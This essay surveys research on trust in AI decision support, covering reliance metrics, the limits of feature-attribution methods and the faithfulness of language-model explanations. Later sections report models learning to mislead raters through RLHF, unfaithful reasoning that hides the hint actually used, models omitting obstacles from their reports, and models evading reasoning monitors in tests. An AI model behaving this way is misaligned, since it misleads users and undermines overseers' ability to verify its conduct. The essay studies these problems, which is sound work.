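# Can trust in AI decision support be sustained when its explanations are imperfect?

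## What does it mean to trust AI advice, and when is trust warranted?

AI decision support is software that recommends a diagnosis, a loan decision, a legal answer or some other choice to a person, who then makes the final decision. Doctors, lenders and judges use these systems, and the public gets similar advice from chatbots. Many of the systems give reasons for their recommendations. Both the recommendation and the reasons can be wrong, so the person has to judge how far to follow them. Psychologists, computer scientists and medical researchers study that judgement as trust and reliance, and they took much of their vocabulary from older research on autopilots and factory controllers.

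In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors from Madrid's public health service held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of these, AI software showed the doctor a running list of possible diagnoses, each with a brief rationale, which the doctor could use or ignore. In the other 120, the software ran without showing the doctor anything. The researchers had picked hard cases, and the software's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations where it was visible. In 29 of those 51, the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion.

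When doctors saw a wrong suggestion from the software, their diagnosis matched it in 29 cases (57%). When the suggestions stayed hidden, the doctor's first diagnosis still matched the wrong suggestion in 19 of 47 cases (40%). Doctors and software make some of the same mistakes about the same difficult patients. The advice could explain at most the difference between the two rates, which was not statistically significant with so few cases. One of the listed affiliations is the company that makes the software.

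The same study has figures on three questions that people often confuse: whether doctors liked the tool, how often it was right, and whether it helped. Doctors rated their satisfaction with it at 4.46 out of 5. Whether that satisfaction was deserved depends on the tool's accuracy, and its main suggestion was right in a little under two thirds of the consultations where doctors could see it. As for whether it helped, the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 75% of consultations with visible suggestions and 65% of those without.

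### Trust and reliance

The standard definition of trust comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an adviser will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of following the advice. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance from what people choose.

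Lee and See treat trust as an attitude towards a system, shaped by beliefs about it. This attitude influences a person's intention to use the system, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Other factors, such as workload, lack of time and the person's confidence in their own ability, also affect whether they use it, so trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".

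Trusting an adviser is different from relying on their advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who may not trust an adviser but still conclude that the recommended product is the best available, or who may trust the adviser in general but turn down a particular recommendation. In the paper's experiment, about 200 people sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake with the help of an AI, and half of them also saw which words had weighed most in the AI's classification. Average trust, measured by questionnaire, was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.40 on a seven-point scale with the highlighted words and 4.45 without them. Yet when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, people who saw the words switched to the AI's answer in 39% of cases, against 30% in the other group, a difference of borderline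 statistical significance.

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) take the stricter view that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), who review 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, caution that people may report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

### When trust is warranted

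Trust is something a user has, but whether it is warranted depends on the system. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) reserves the word "trustworthiness" for the property of a system that would justify trusting it. Trust and trustworthiness are only loosely connected, since some users will not trust even an excellent model and people often trust poor ones.

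Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds that level and leads people to use a system where they should not. Their example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not step in when the automatic navigation malfunctioned. When trust is too low, which they call distrust, people leave useful systems idle, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers.

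Matching trust to a system's average capability is a weak test, so Lee and See add two finer ones. Resolution is how sharply trust responds to differences in capability, so a user who trusts a superb system and a mediocre one almost equally has poor resolution. Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular function or moment instead of the system as a whole. Doctors interviewed for *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (2026) showed a good deal of functional specificity. Some valued the software's "normal" results because they could send patients home sooner. With "abnormal" results they were more inclined to wait for the radiologist, because the tool had been set to miss as little as possible and tended to raise false alarms.

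Lee and See name three grounds for trust. Performance is the system's record of getting things right. Process is how the system works and whether that suits the task. Purpose is what its designers built it to do. Most explanations of AI advice describe process, and a user who has no record of performance to judge by may rely heavily on them.

A doctor with well-calibrated trust in a tool that is right nine times in ten still has to work out which recommendations are wrong, so researchers also assess reliance case by case. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance is following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

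How close a person can come to appropriate reliance depends on the kind of errors the AI makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person could learn to spot, from random ones, which do not. If all the errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow the AI if it is better than the person on average, and never if it is worse. Only systematic errors make it possible for the person and the AI together to outperform either alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

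Visser and colleagues think the usual vocabulary of trust is incomplete, and suggest treating distrust as a separate dimension, a vigilance that can exist alongside high trust. A business partner, for example, may pursue a deal eagerly and still check the figures. Lowering a user's trust would reduce over-reliance, but it would also reduce reliance on good advice. Users need to be able to notice reasons for refusing advice instead. The idea is attractive, but by the researchers' own account few studies have tested it.

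### Explanations, correct and faithful

An explanation might supply those reasons for refusing, or it might make wrong advice more persuasive. Much depends on its form, and a user may meet any of these:

- Feature weights are scores for how much each input counted towards the output. A loan officer might see that income pushed an application towards approval and a missed payment pushed it the other way. With text, the display often highlights the influential words, as in the hotel-review experiment.
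- A heatmap does the same for images by colouring the regions that most affected the result.
- Examples are past cases that resemble the present one, shown with their outcomes.
- A written rationale is a justification in ordinary sentences, like the ones the Madrid doctors saw beside each diagnosis.
- A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer.

Many explanations are post-hoc, meaning a separate method or the model itself produces them after the decision. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, so it looks like a record of how the model reached it, but the order alone does not guarantee that it is one.

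An explanation can be judged on two qualities, and it can have either one without the other. It is correct if what it says about the case is true, and faithful if it reflects what determined the model's output.

An explanation can accurately show how a model reached its advice without giving a true reason to accept it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to predict a patient's age from a chest X-ray, then presented it to clinicians as a pneumonia detector. In one example, the heatmap highlighted bones outside the lungs, where signs of age such as low bone density appear. The heatmap accurately showed what the model had used, but it gave no grounds for diagnosing pneumonia, which the patient did not have.

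Now suppose that the same age-driven model correctly diagnoses pneumonia in an 85-year-old, and a language model adds a note pointing out a cloudy patch in the left lung. The note is correct, since the patch is there and is good evidence of pneumonia, but it is unfaithful because the diagnosis was based on the patient's age and not on the patch. A doctor who checks the note against the image will find it correct, and may then trust the model more, even though it will misdiagnose the next healthy 85-year-old.

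A correct explanation helps the doctor with the current patient and can reduce the time and effort needed to check the AI's advice. A faithful explanation helps the doctor judge the system, including how it will behave on other patients. Neither shows whether the recommendation itself is right. Raees and Papangelis point to work on cases where the AI's answer is right but its explanation is wrong, and on the reverse.

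### How experiments measure reliance

The Madrid study needed a hidden-advice group because nobody knew what a given doctor would have said without the software. Most experiments instead have each person answer a question, see the advice, and answer again. Psychologists call this the judge-adviser design, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used it or a version with more steps. Medical researchers use it too. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026), six intensive-care doctors checked each chest X-ray for a collapsed lung and recorded their answer, then saw the same image with the AI's heatmap and gave a final diagnosis.

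When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (2016) illustrates the weight of advice with an example. Someone estimates the flight distance from Paris to Amsterdam at 400 km, is advised that it is 500 km, and settles on 450 km. The estimate moved 50 km out of a possible 100 km toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully.

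People generally give advice less weight than they should. The average of two independent and well-meant estimates is usually more accurate than either, which would favour moving about halfway towards the advice, a weight of 0.5. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with some 17,000 participants and found that people moved 32% of the way towards advice from a source that seemed poor, 37% towards a neutral one and 48% towards one that seemed good. These averages can hide how individuals respond. A mean of 0.3 could come from everyone moving about a third of the way, or from three in ten people adopting the advice completely and the rest ignoring it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) repeats an earlier warning about such mixtures.

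A more basic limit of the weight of advice is that it measures how far people move towards advice without distinguishing right advice from wrong. It also fits poorly with yes-or-no decisions, which have no halfway point. For these decisions, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that include only cases in which either the person or the AI, but not both, was right at the start. This leaves four possible outcomes.

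| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct switch to the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on oneself |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Relative AI reliance is how often a person whose first answer is wrong switches to the right answer after getting right advice. Relative self-reliance is how often a person whose first answer is right keeps it after getting wrong advice. Both range from 0 to 1, and both are needed to describe how someone uses advice. Someone who never changes an answer scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, while someone who always defers scores the opposite. In the hotel-review experiment, people who saw no highlighted words scored 0.30 on AI reliance and 0.72 on self-reliance, so they usually kept their right answers when the advice was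 wrong, but they also usually kept their wrong answers when the advice was right.

Excluding cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start removes the ambiguity of the Madrid figures, since a shared mistake no longer counts as over-reliance. But the two-step design this requires can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. As Schoeffer and colleagues note, people at work often see the advice and the case together and never form a separate first opinion, and anyone who has committed to an answer may cling to it.

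### What an ideal decision-maker would do

In all of these case-by-case measures, reliance is scored with hindsight. Suppose that, on the available evidence, an AI's answer is 90% likely to be right and the doctor's own answer is 60% likely to be right. Following the AI is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong, but the scoring above would count every such case as over-reliance.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the standard definition on similar grounds. The definition treats close calls and obvious mistakes alike, and it can produce contradictory diagnoses. If people with AI help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they would have gained by following the AI more often, which suggests under-reliance. Yet when researchers count individual cases in such experiments, they often find that most of the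 losses came from accepting wrong advice, which the standard definition labels over-reliance.

Their alternative is to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the likelier one. The benchmark is this decision-maker's expected score, which is the highest anyone could expect from choosing between the two answers. The baseline is the higher of two scores, one from always following the AI and the other from always following the person. If the benchmark and baseline are close, there was little to gain from combining person and AI, and researchers can learn little about good reliance from an experiment on that task.

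Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They divide the shortfall from the benchmark into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose a lender and an AI disagree on ten loan applications, and the evidence favours the AI on six and the lender on four. A lender who follows the AI on all ten suffers only reliance loss. One who follows it on six picked at random relies on it the right amount, so the whole loss is discrimination loss. The two losses need different remedies, because telling the second lender to trust the AI less would not improve the choice of cases.

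In this framework, an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from explanations, because they contain no information beyond the case and the recommendation, and the ideal decision-maker already knows how the AI's recommendations relate to the truth. Real people lack that knowledge, so an explanation can help them only by partly compensating for what they don't know.

### How a gain in accuracy can hide a loss

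Many experiments report only how often the final decision was right. That figure mixes two skills, and a little arithmetic separates them. Schoeffer and colleagues observe that, in a choice between two options, a final decision is right either because the person followed right advice or because the person overrode wrong advice. Their sum can be written as

final accuracy = a·c + (1 − a)·r

Here a is the AI's accuracy, and c is how often the person agrees with the AI when it is right. Error recovery, r, is how often the person still decides correctly when the AI is wrong.

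In a hypothetical case, an AI is right 80% of the time. Without explanations, people agree with 90% of its right advice and recover from 25% of its errors, so their accuracy is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 77%. After the designers add persuasive explanations, people agree with 95% of its right advice but recover from only 10% of its errors, so their accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 78%.

With explanations, people's accuracy rises to 78%, but only because they follow the AI's advice more often and that advice is usually right. Out of 1,000 decisions the AI gets 200 wrong, and people catch 20 of those errors with explanations, down from 50 without them. They also still do worse than the AI alone, which is right 80% of the time.

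If the AI is right only 60% of the time, as it might be on harder cases or on patients unlike those in its training data, the same change in behaviour lowers accuracy from 64% to 61%. The change improves accuracy only when the AI is right more than 75% of the time, because only then do five extra points of agreement outweigh fifteen points of lost error recovery. An explanation that passes its test with a good model could therefore do harm with a weaker one, even though people respond to it in the same way. The formula also gives serious mistakes no extra weight, so a one-point gain in accuracy would be poor compensation if the 30 errors that people no longer catch were missed cancers.

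Schoeffer and colleagues give a starker, hypothetical example. An AI is right 70% of the time, and people follow half of its advice without being able to tell good from bad, so they are right 50% of the time. Two explanations each raise that to 60%. With the first, people follow only 30% of the AI's advice, all of it right, and catch all of its errors. With the second, they follow 90% of the advice, including all of its errors.

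## How imperfect are AI explanations, and are they getting worse?

Most explanations of AI advice come either from separate programs that produce feature weights and heatmaps or from language models that explain their own answers. Both kinds were imperfect from the start, and almost all the evidence of recent change concerns language models.

### How LIME and SHAP produce feature weights

LIME and SHAP are two of the most widely used methods for producing feature weights. Both rerun the model on altered versions of a case and record how the output changes.

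Take an invented example in which a lender's model gives an applicant an approval score of 52 out of 100. She has a high income and has missed a payment. To see how much either fact counted, the program hides it by putting in an average applicant's value instead, then reruns the model. Two facts allow four combinations:

| What the model sees | Approval score | Weight in LIME |
|---|---|---|
| High income and missed payment | 52 | 1 |
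| High income only | 72 | 1/3 |
| Missed payment only | 46 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 50 | 1/9 |

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It has four steps:

1. Make many variations of the case by hiding random sets of its features.
2. Run the model on each variation and record the output.
3. Weight each variation by how close it is to the original case.
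4. Fit a simple formula to the weighted results, in which each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Those amounts are the explanation.

With the weights in the table, the best-fitting formula starts at 59, adds 10 for the high income and subtracts 16 for the missed payment, so the missed payment looks like the more important factor. The formula gives the applicant 53, one point above her real score of 52. It cannot match the model exactly because the missed payment lowers the model's score by 20 points when income is high but by only 4 when income is average, and the formula has to subtract the same amount in both cases.

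SHAP takes its method from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members. As Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe it, the calculation starts from a base value, the model's average output, and reveals the features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change it causes. The credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders:

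φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the weight of feature i, M is the number of features, and S runs over every set of features that excludes i. The last bracket is the change in output from adding feature i to S, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

In the loan example, the base value is 50. If the program reveals income first, income adds 22 and the missed payment then subtracts 20. If it reveals the missed payment first, the missed payment subtracts 4 and income then adds 6. The averages are +14 for income and −12 for the missed payment, and 50 + 14 − 12 = 52.

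Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up feature weights, only Shapley values have three properties together. The weights sum to the model's output, and a missing feature gets a weight of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that feature's weight does not fall.

SHAP therefore ranks income as the main factor, while LIME ranks the missed payment first, although both use the same four scores and both calculations are correct. LIME describes how the model behaves for applicants close to this one, while SHAP divides up the difference between her score and the average. An applicant who saw only one list would have no reason to suspect that the other existed.

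SHAP programs also take shortcuts in real cases. Ten features can come in more than 3.6 million orders, so the programs estimate the average from a sample or by regression. Many also assume that the features are independent, which means running the model on combinations that hardly occur, such as a large salary with no job. LIME picks its variations at random, so two runs on one case can give different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME was fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

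Rough weights can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether a message came from an online discussion group on Christianity or one on atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out test messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of the message headers that its test accuracy did not reveal.

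Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a simple formula may fail to describe a complicated model's behavior, even for cases similar to the one being explained. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that a simple stand-in for a model must leave something out to be useful, because if it matched the model completely, people could understand the model itself and would not need the stand-in. Some researchers conclude that high-stakes decisions call for models simple enough to understand directly.

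### Methods disagree on the same case

The loan example has just two features, and I chose its numbers to produce a conflict.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used AI explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another explanation of the same refusal.

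The researchers then ran six methods on four datasets and compared how they ranked the features, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders. On records of criminal defendants, which had only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negative correlations for some defendants. The methods agreed less on news articles, where most pairs put fewer than one in ten of their 11 most important words in the same position.

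On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when both divided the image into patches, with a correlation of 0.90, but two methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Disagreement tended to grow with the number of features and, on some measures, with the complexity of the model, which is a bad sign for applying these methods to larger systems.

Disagreement between methods does not show which one is wrong, and the data scientists had no good way to find out. In a further study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. A doctor or loan officer usually sees only one explanation, chosen by someone else.

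### What feature weights cannot reveal

People often read a feature weight as a guide to what would happen if the feature changed. A rejected borrower might take a positive weight on credit score to mean that a higher score would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that for two common methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, this inference can be no better than a guess.

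A borrower who wants to know how a small change in her credit score would affect a model's prediction may not find out from SHAP. SHAP's weights must add up to the difference between her prediction and the average, so if credit score is the model's only feature, its weight is the whole difference. If her prediction happens to equal the average, her score gets a weight of zero, whether the model's output is rising steeply, falling steeply or flat at that score. This happens because the weight compares her with other borrowers, including some with very different scores.

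The general theorem covers any method whose weights add up in this way and which treats each feature separately when the model does. It also requires a model flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way further off, as neural networks can. Suppose someone uses the weights to decide between two possibilities, for example whether raising the credit score raises or lowers the output. Call the two error-free rates sensitivity (how often the test detects the second possibility when it holds) and specificity (how often it leaves the first standing when that holds). In the worst case,

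specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the problem arises in ordinary models, which a worst-case theorem can't show. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, then compared the weights the explanations gave each feature with what happened when they changed that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at finding which direction of change would help and which features the model ignored. LIME and methods that measure the model's local slope could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

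A simpler way to answer the borrower's question is to run the model again with a higher credit score and see how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues found that repeating such queries could outperform complicated attribution methods once someone had defined the question exactly. The lender can do this easily, but the borrower usually cannot unless the lender provides a way to test changes.

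*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a newer, computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be at once faithful to the model, stable across equally good models and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. Income and rent, for example, carry much of the same information, so two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. A faithful explanation would then have to rank income first for one model and rent first for the other, and the ranking may flip when the lender retrains the model on similar data. Leaving income and rent unranked gives up completeness, but it may be the most honest choice.

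These limits come from compressing a complicated model into a short list of numbers. LIME and SHAP have had them since they were introduced, so the limits are not a sign that explanations are getting worse.

### Why a language model's reasoning may not explain its answer

Running LIME on a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes a lot of computation, and most users would not know what to do with the result, so they get the model's own explanation instead. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call such explanations "highly plausible" and "questionably faithful". One reason they give is that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate record of how it reached that answer.

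Reasoning traces look more promising because they help a model get hard questions right, but text can help produce an answer without explaining it. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard and whose memory is wiped every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The board holds what the person needs to continue, which may be only the results of mental calculations, or private abbreviations that an onlooker would misread.

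Their other example is the first six Catalan numbers: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can use each number to calculate the next, so the first five help to produce 42, but someone who reads the list does not learn the rule. This shows that a useful trace can be incomplete, though not how often traces mislead in practice.

In early experiments, Turpin and colleagues (2023) and researchers at Anthropic (2025) planted hints to the answer in the questions they gave to models, then checked whether a model that followed a hint mentioned it. The explanations often left out the hint and gave other plausible reasons for the answer. Newer models follow such hints less often, which shows that they resist hints better but leaves fewer cases for testing whether their explanations are faithful.

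### Testing explanations by what they predict

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from what an explanation ought to be good for. If it reveals how a model decides, it should help an observer to predict the model's answers to similar cases. Their test goes as follows:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
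2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same dataset, differing in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question and answer and predicts how the first model will answer the similar case. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the similar case, and the researchers check both predictions.

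The result is the normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them. The explanations have added 9 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3, meaning that they removed three in ten of the predictor's errors. An NSG of 1 would mean perfect prediction, 0 would mean the explanations didn't help, and a negative value would mean they misled the predictor on balance. Dividing by the room for improvement gives the same score to a rise from 90% to 93%, which looks much smaller but also removes three in ten errors.

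Mayne and colleagues applied this to 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, using 7,000 pairs of questions and similar cases. The questions came from seven datasets covering topics such as diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Five predictor models made the forecasts. Explanations improved the forecasts for all 18 models, by 11% to 37% after adjusting for room to improve. Before that adjustment, accuracy rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points.

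This is good evidence that the explanations contain real information about how models decide, but also that they leave a lot out, since even the best removed little more than a third of the predictor's errors. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that sometimes answers the same question differently can't be predicted perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model, the researchers estimated that randomness limited the possible gain to about 78%, and the actual gain was 36%.

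The gain also differed widely between subjects. Across models, it was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas. In roughly 5–15% of cases, the explanation was what the researchers call highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the similar case wrong after reading it. The smallest models had the highest rates, around 13–15%, while the leading ones were mostly between 6% and 9%.

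In one of those cases, researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model's answer was to go straight, and its explanation gave the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. The car should still have gone straight under that principle, but GPT-5.2's answer was now to swerve. Someone who read only the first answer would have seen a clear, defensible rule and no mention of sex.

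On the income questions, changes in education or occupation were more likely to produce misleading explanations than changes in sex or race, so we can't assume that most misleading explanations hide a bias of this kind. Mayne and colleagues think the main cause is models' limited ability to describe how they use the features that matter to the task.

To test whether a model's explanations contain information about itself that an outsider could not work out, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful in all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points of NSG, which counts against the view that self-explanations are pure invention. But the borrowed explanations kept most of the benefit. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 36% with their own explanations and 32% with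 borrowed ones. Much of what an explanation supplies is therefore a sensible reason for the answer that any capable model could have written.

Larger models did not do worse on this test, at least up to early 2026, as we would expect if explanations deteriorated as models grew. In the Qwen 3 family, the gain rose with every increase in size, and the Gemma 3 models also tended to improve. The commercial models showed no clear trend. Very weak models seem to explain themselves badly, but beyond a modest level of ability, extra size helped little.

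The test covers less than its name might suggest. The questions had two possible answers, and the models had no evident reason to conceal anything. The predictors were also models, so the gains do not measure how much a patient or loan officer would learn from the same text. Herrewijnen and colleagues object more generally to tests that alter the question, because language models can change their answers over trivial differences in wording. Mayne and colleagues reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by drawing the similar cases from real data.

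### Training on approval

Companies train chat models partly by having people rate or compare answers, then making answers like the preferred ones more likely. This works well when the raters can tell which answers are right, but when they can't, the training rewards a convincing wrong answer as much as a right one.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval, giving people three to ten minutes to judge each answer to a programming problem or a question about a long text. After training, the models convinced people more often but were not correct more often. People accepted wrong answers more often than before, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Rewarding approval under time pressure had this effect even though the researchers had not asked for deception.

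Those were 2024 models, and raters with more time or better tools would be harder to fool. Later work suggests that the problem persists. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong. They suspect several causes, including training for coherent and helpful replies and a tendency to agree with the user. The studies don't show how much of this persuasiveness comes from training on approval.

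Mayne and colleagues, however, examined successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model, and found signs that its explanations became more faithful during the later stages of training, when developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. This does not contradict Wen and colleagues, because those stages involve more than human approval. Training could make explanations more informative on average and also make the wrong ones harder to spot. Good experience with the explanations would then make users less suspicious of the bad ones.

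Levy and colleagues point out that some training methods reward only the final answer, so the reasoning trace can take any form that helps to produce it. The trace may therefore be less polished for readers than the explanation in the reply. Users often cannot benefit from this, because many chatbots show an automatic summary instead of the trace. The summary can omit a doubt or a discarded alternative, and users cannot check it against the original.

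### What the laboratories reported in late 2026

The models in Mayne and colleagues' test are at least a generation old, and reports on their successors are mixed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that year. They scored about the same on most other alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

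That failure matters a good deal to someone relying on advice. Suppose a lawyer asks for a summary of the risks in five contracts and one file will not open. If the summary covers the other four without mentioning this, every sentence may be accurate and the lawyer may still sign a contract that nobody has read. The omission is harder to catch than a false statement, which the lawyer could check against the contract. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, so at least part of the problem is easy to fix.

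Anthropic is concerned that models may need to write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. This is an improvement in ability, but a short reasoning trace may no longer be a sign of a simple problem, and steps that once appeared in the text may now take place entirely inside the model.

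Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In a September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI reported that Astra-class models could evade the programs that monitor their reasoning. This finding came largely from tests in which researchers had told the models to try. OpenAI had seen no evidence of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. Astra was also less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, though its reasoning gives outsiders less to verify that behaviour with.

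These reports do not measure the quality of explanations on one fixed test over several years, so nobody can say how much better or worse explanations have become overall. They do show a risk that written reasoning will reveal less as models improve. That risk is partly why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has shifted from seeking a complete account of how models work to safety research that could produce useful results within 6 to 18 months.

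Anthropic already uses some of that research, building monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. They could reveal a step that the written reasoning leaves out. But they need access to the model's internals, which Anthropic's engineers have and a doctor or borrower reading its advice does not.

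## How does trust in an AI adviser grow and fall?

A doctor or borrower who cannot look inside a model can still judge it by how its advice turns out. But people have opinions about computers before they get any advice, and what they learn later depends on whether they find out which advice was wrong.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Researchers have disagreed about whether people trust algorithms too little or too much. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which people forecast how well business students would do on their course, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Some participants first saw a statistical model make forecasts, while others saw human forecasts, both or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's next forecasts or a human's (usually their own) would determine their pay.

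Human errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

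In contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, which they called algorithm appreciation. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, but the researchers told half that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The weight of advice, which measures how far people moved from their first guess toward the advice, averaged 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. Collins records in *Algorithm aversion* that researchers had predicted the reverse. The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and when they had expertise in forecasting.

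These findings are compatible, because the people in Logg and colleagues' experiment knew nothing about the algorithm's record. In *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, Schultze and Darrah likewise describe aversion as depending on seeing the algorithm perform before deciding. Numerical forecasts are almost never exactly right, so anyone who compares a model's forecasts with the outcomes will repeatedly see errors.

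People can also think better of an algorithm after seeing it work. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) describes a study in which people felt more positive about AI's ethical advice once they saw how good it could be. In Antoniou's *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025), people who evaluated answers to economic questions did not systematically favour those written by humans over those written by machines.

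### Stated and observed accuracy

A vendor's accuracy figure is often the first thing a user learns about a system. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) had people predict the outcomes of speed dates with the help of a model, and gave different groups different figures for its accuracy. People who saw a higher figure trusted the model more and followed it more often. The stated figure mattered less once they had seen how often the model was right in practice. It therefore has the most influence on users who never see results, such as a doctor who refers patients to a specialist and does not hear back.

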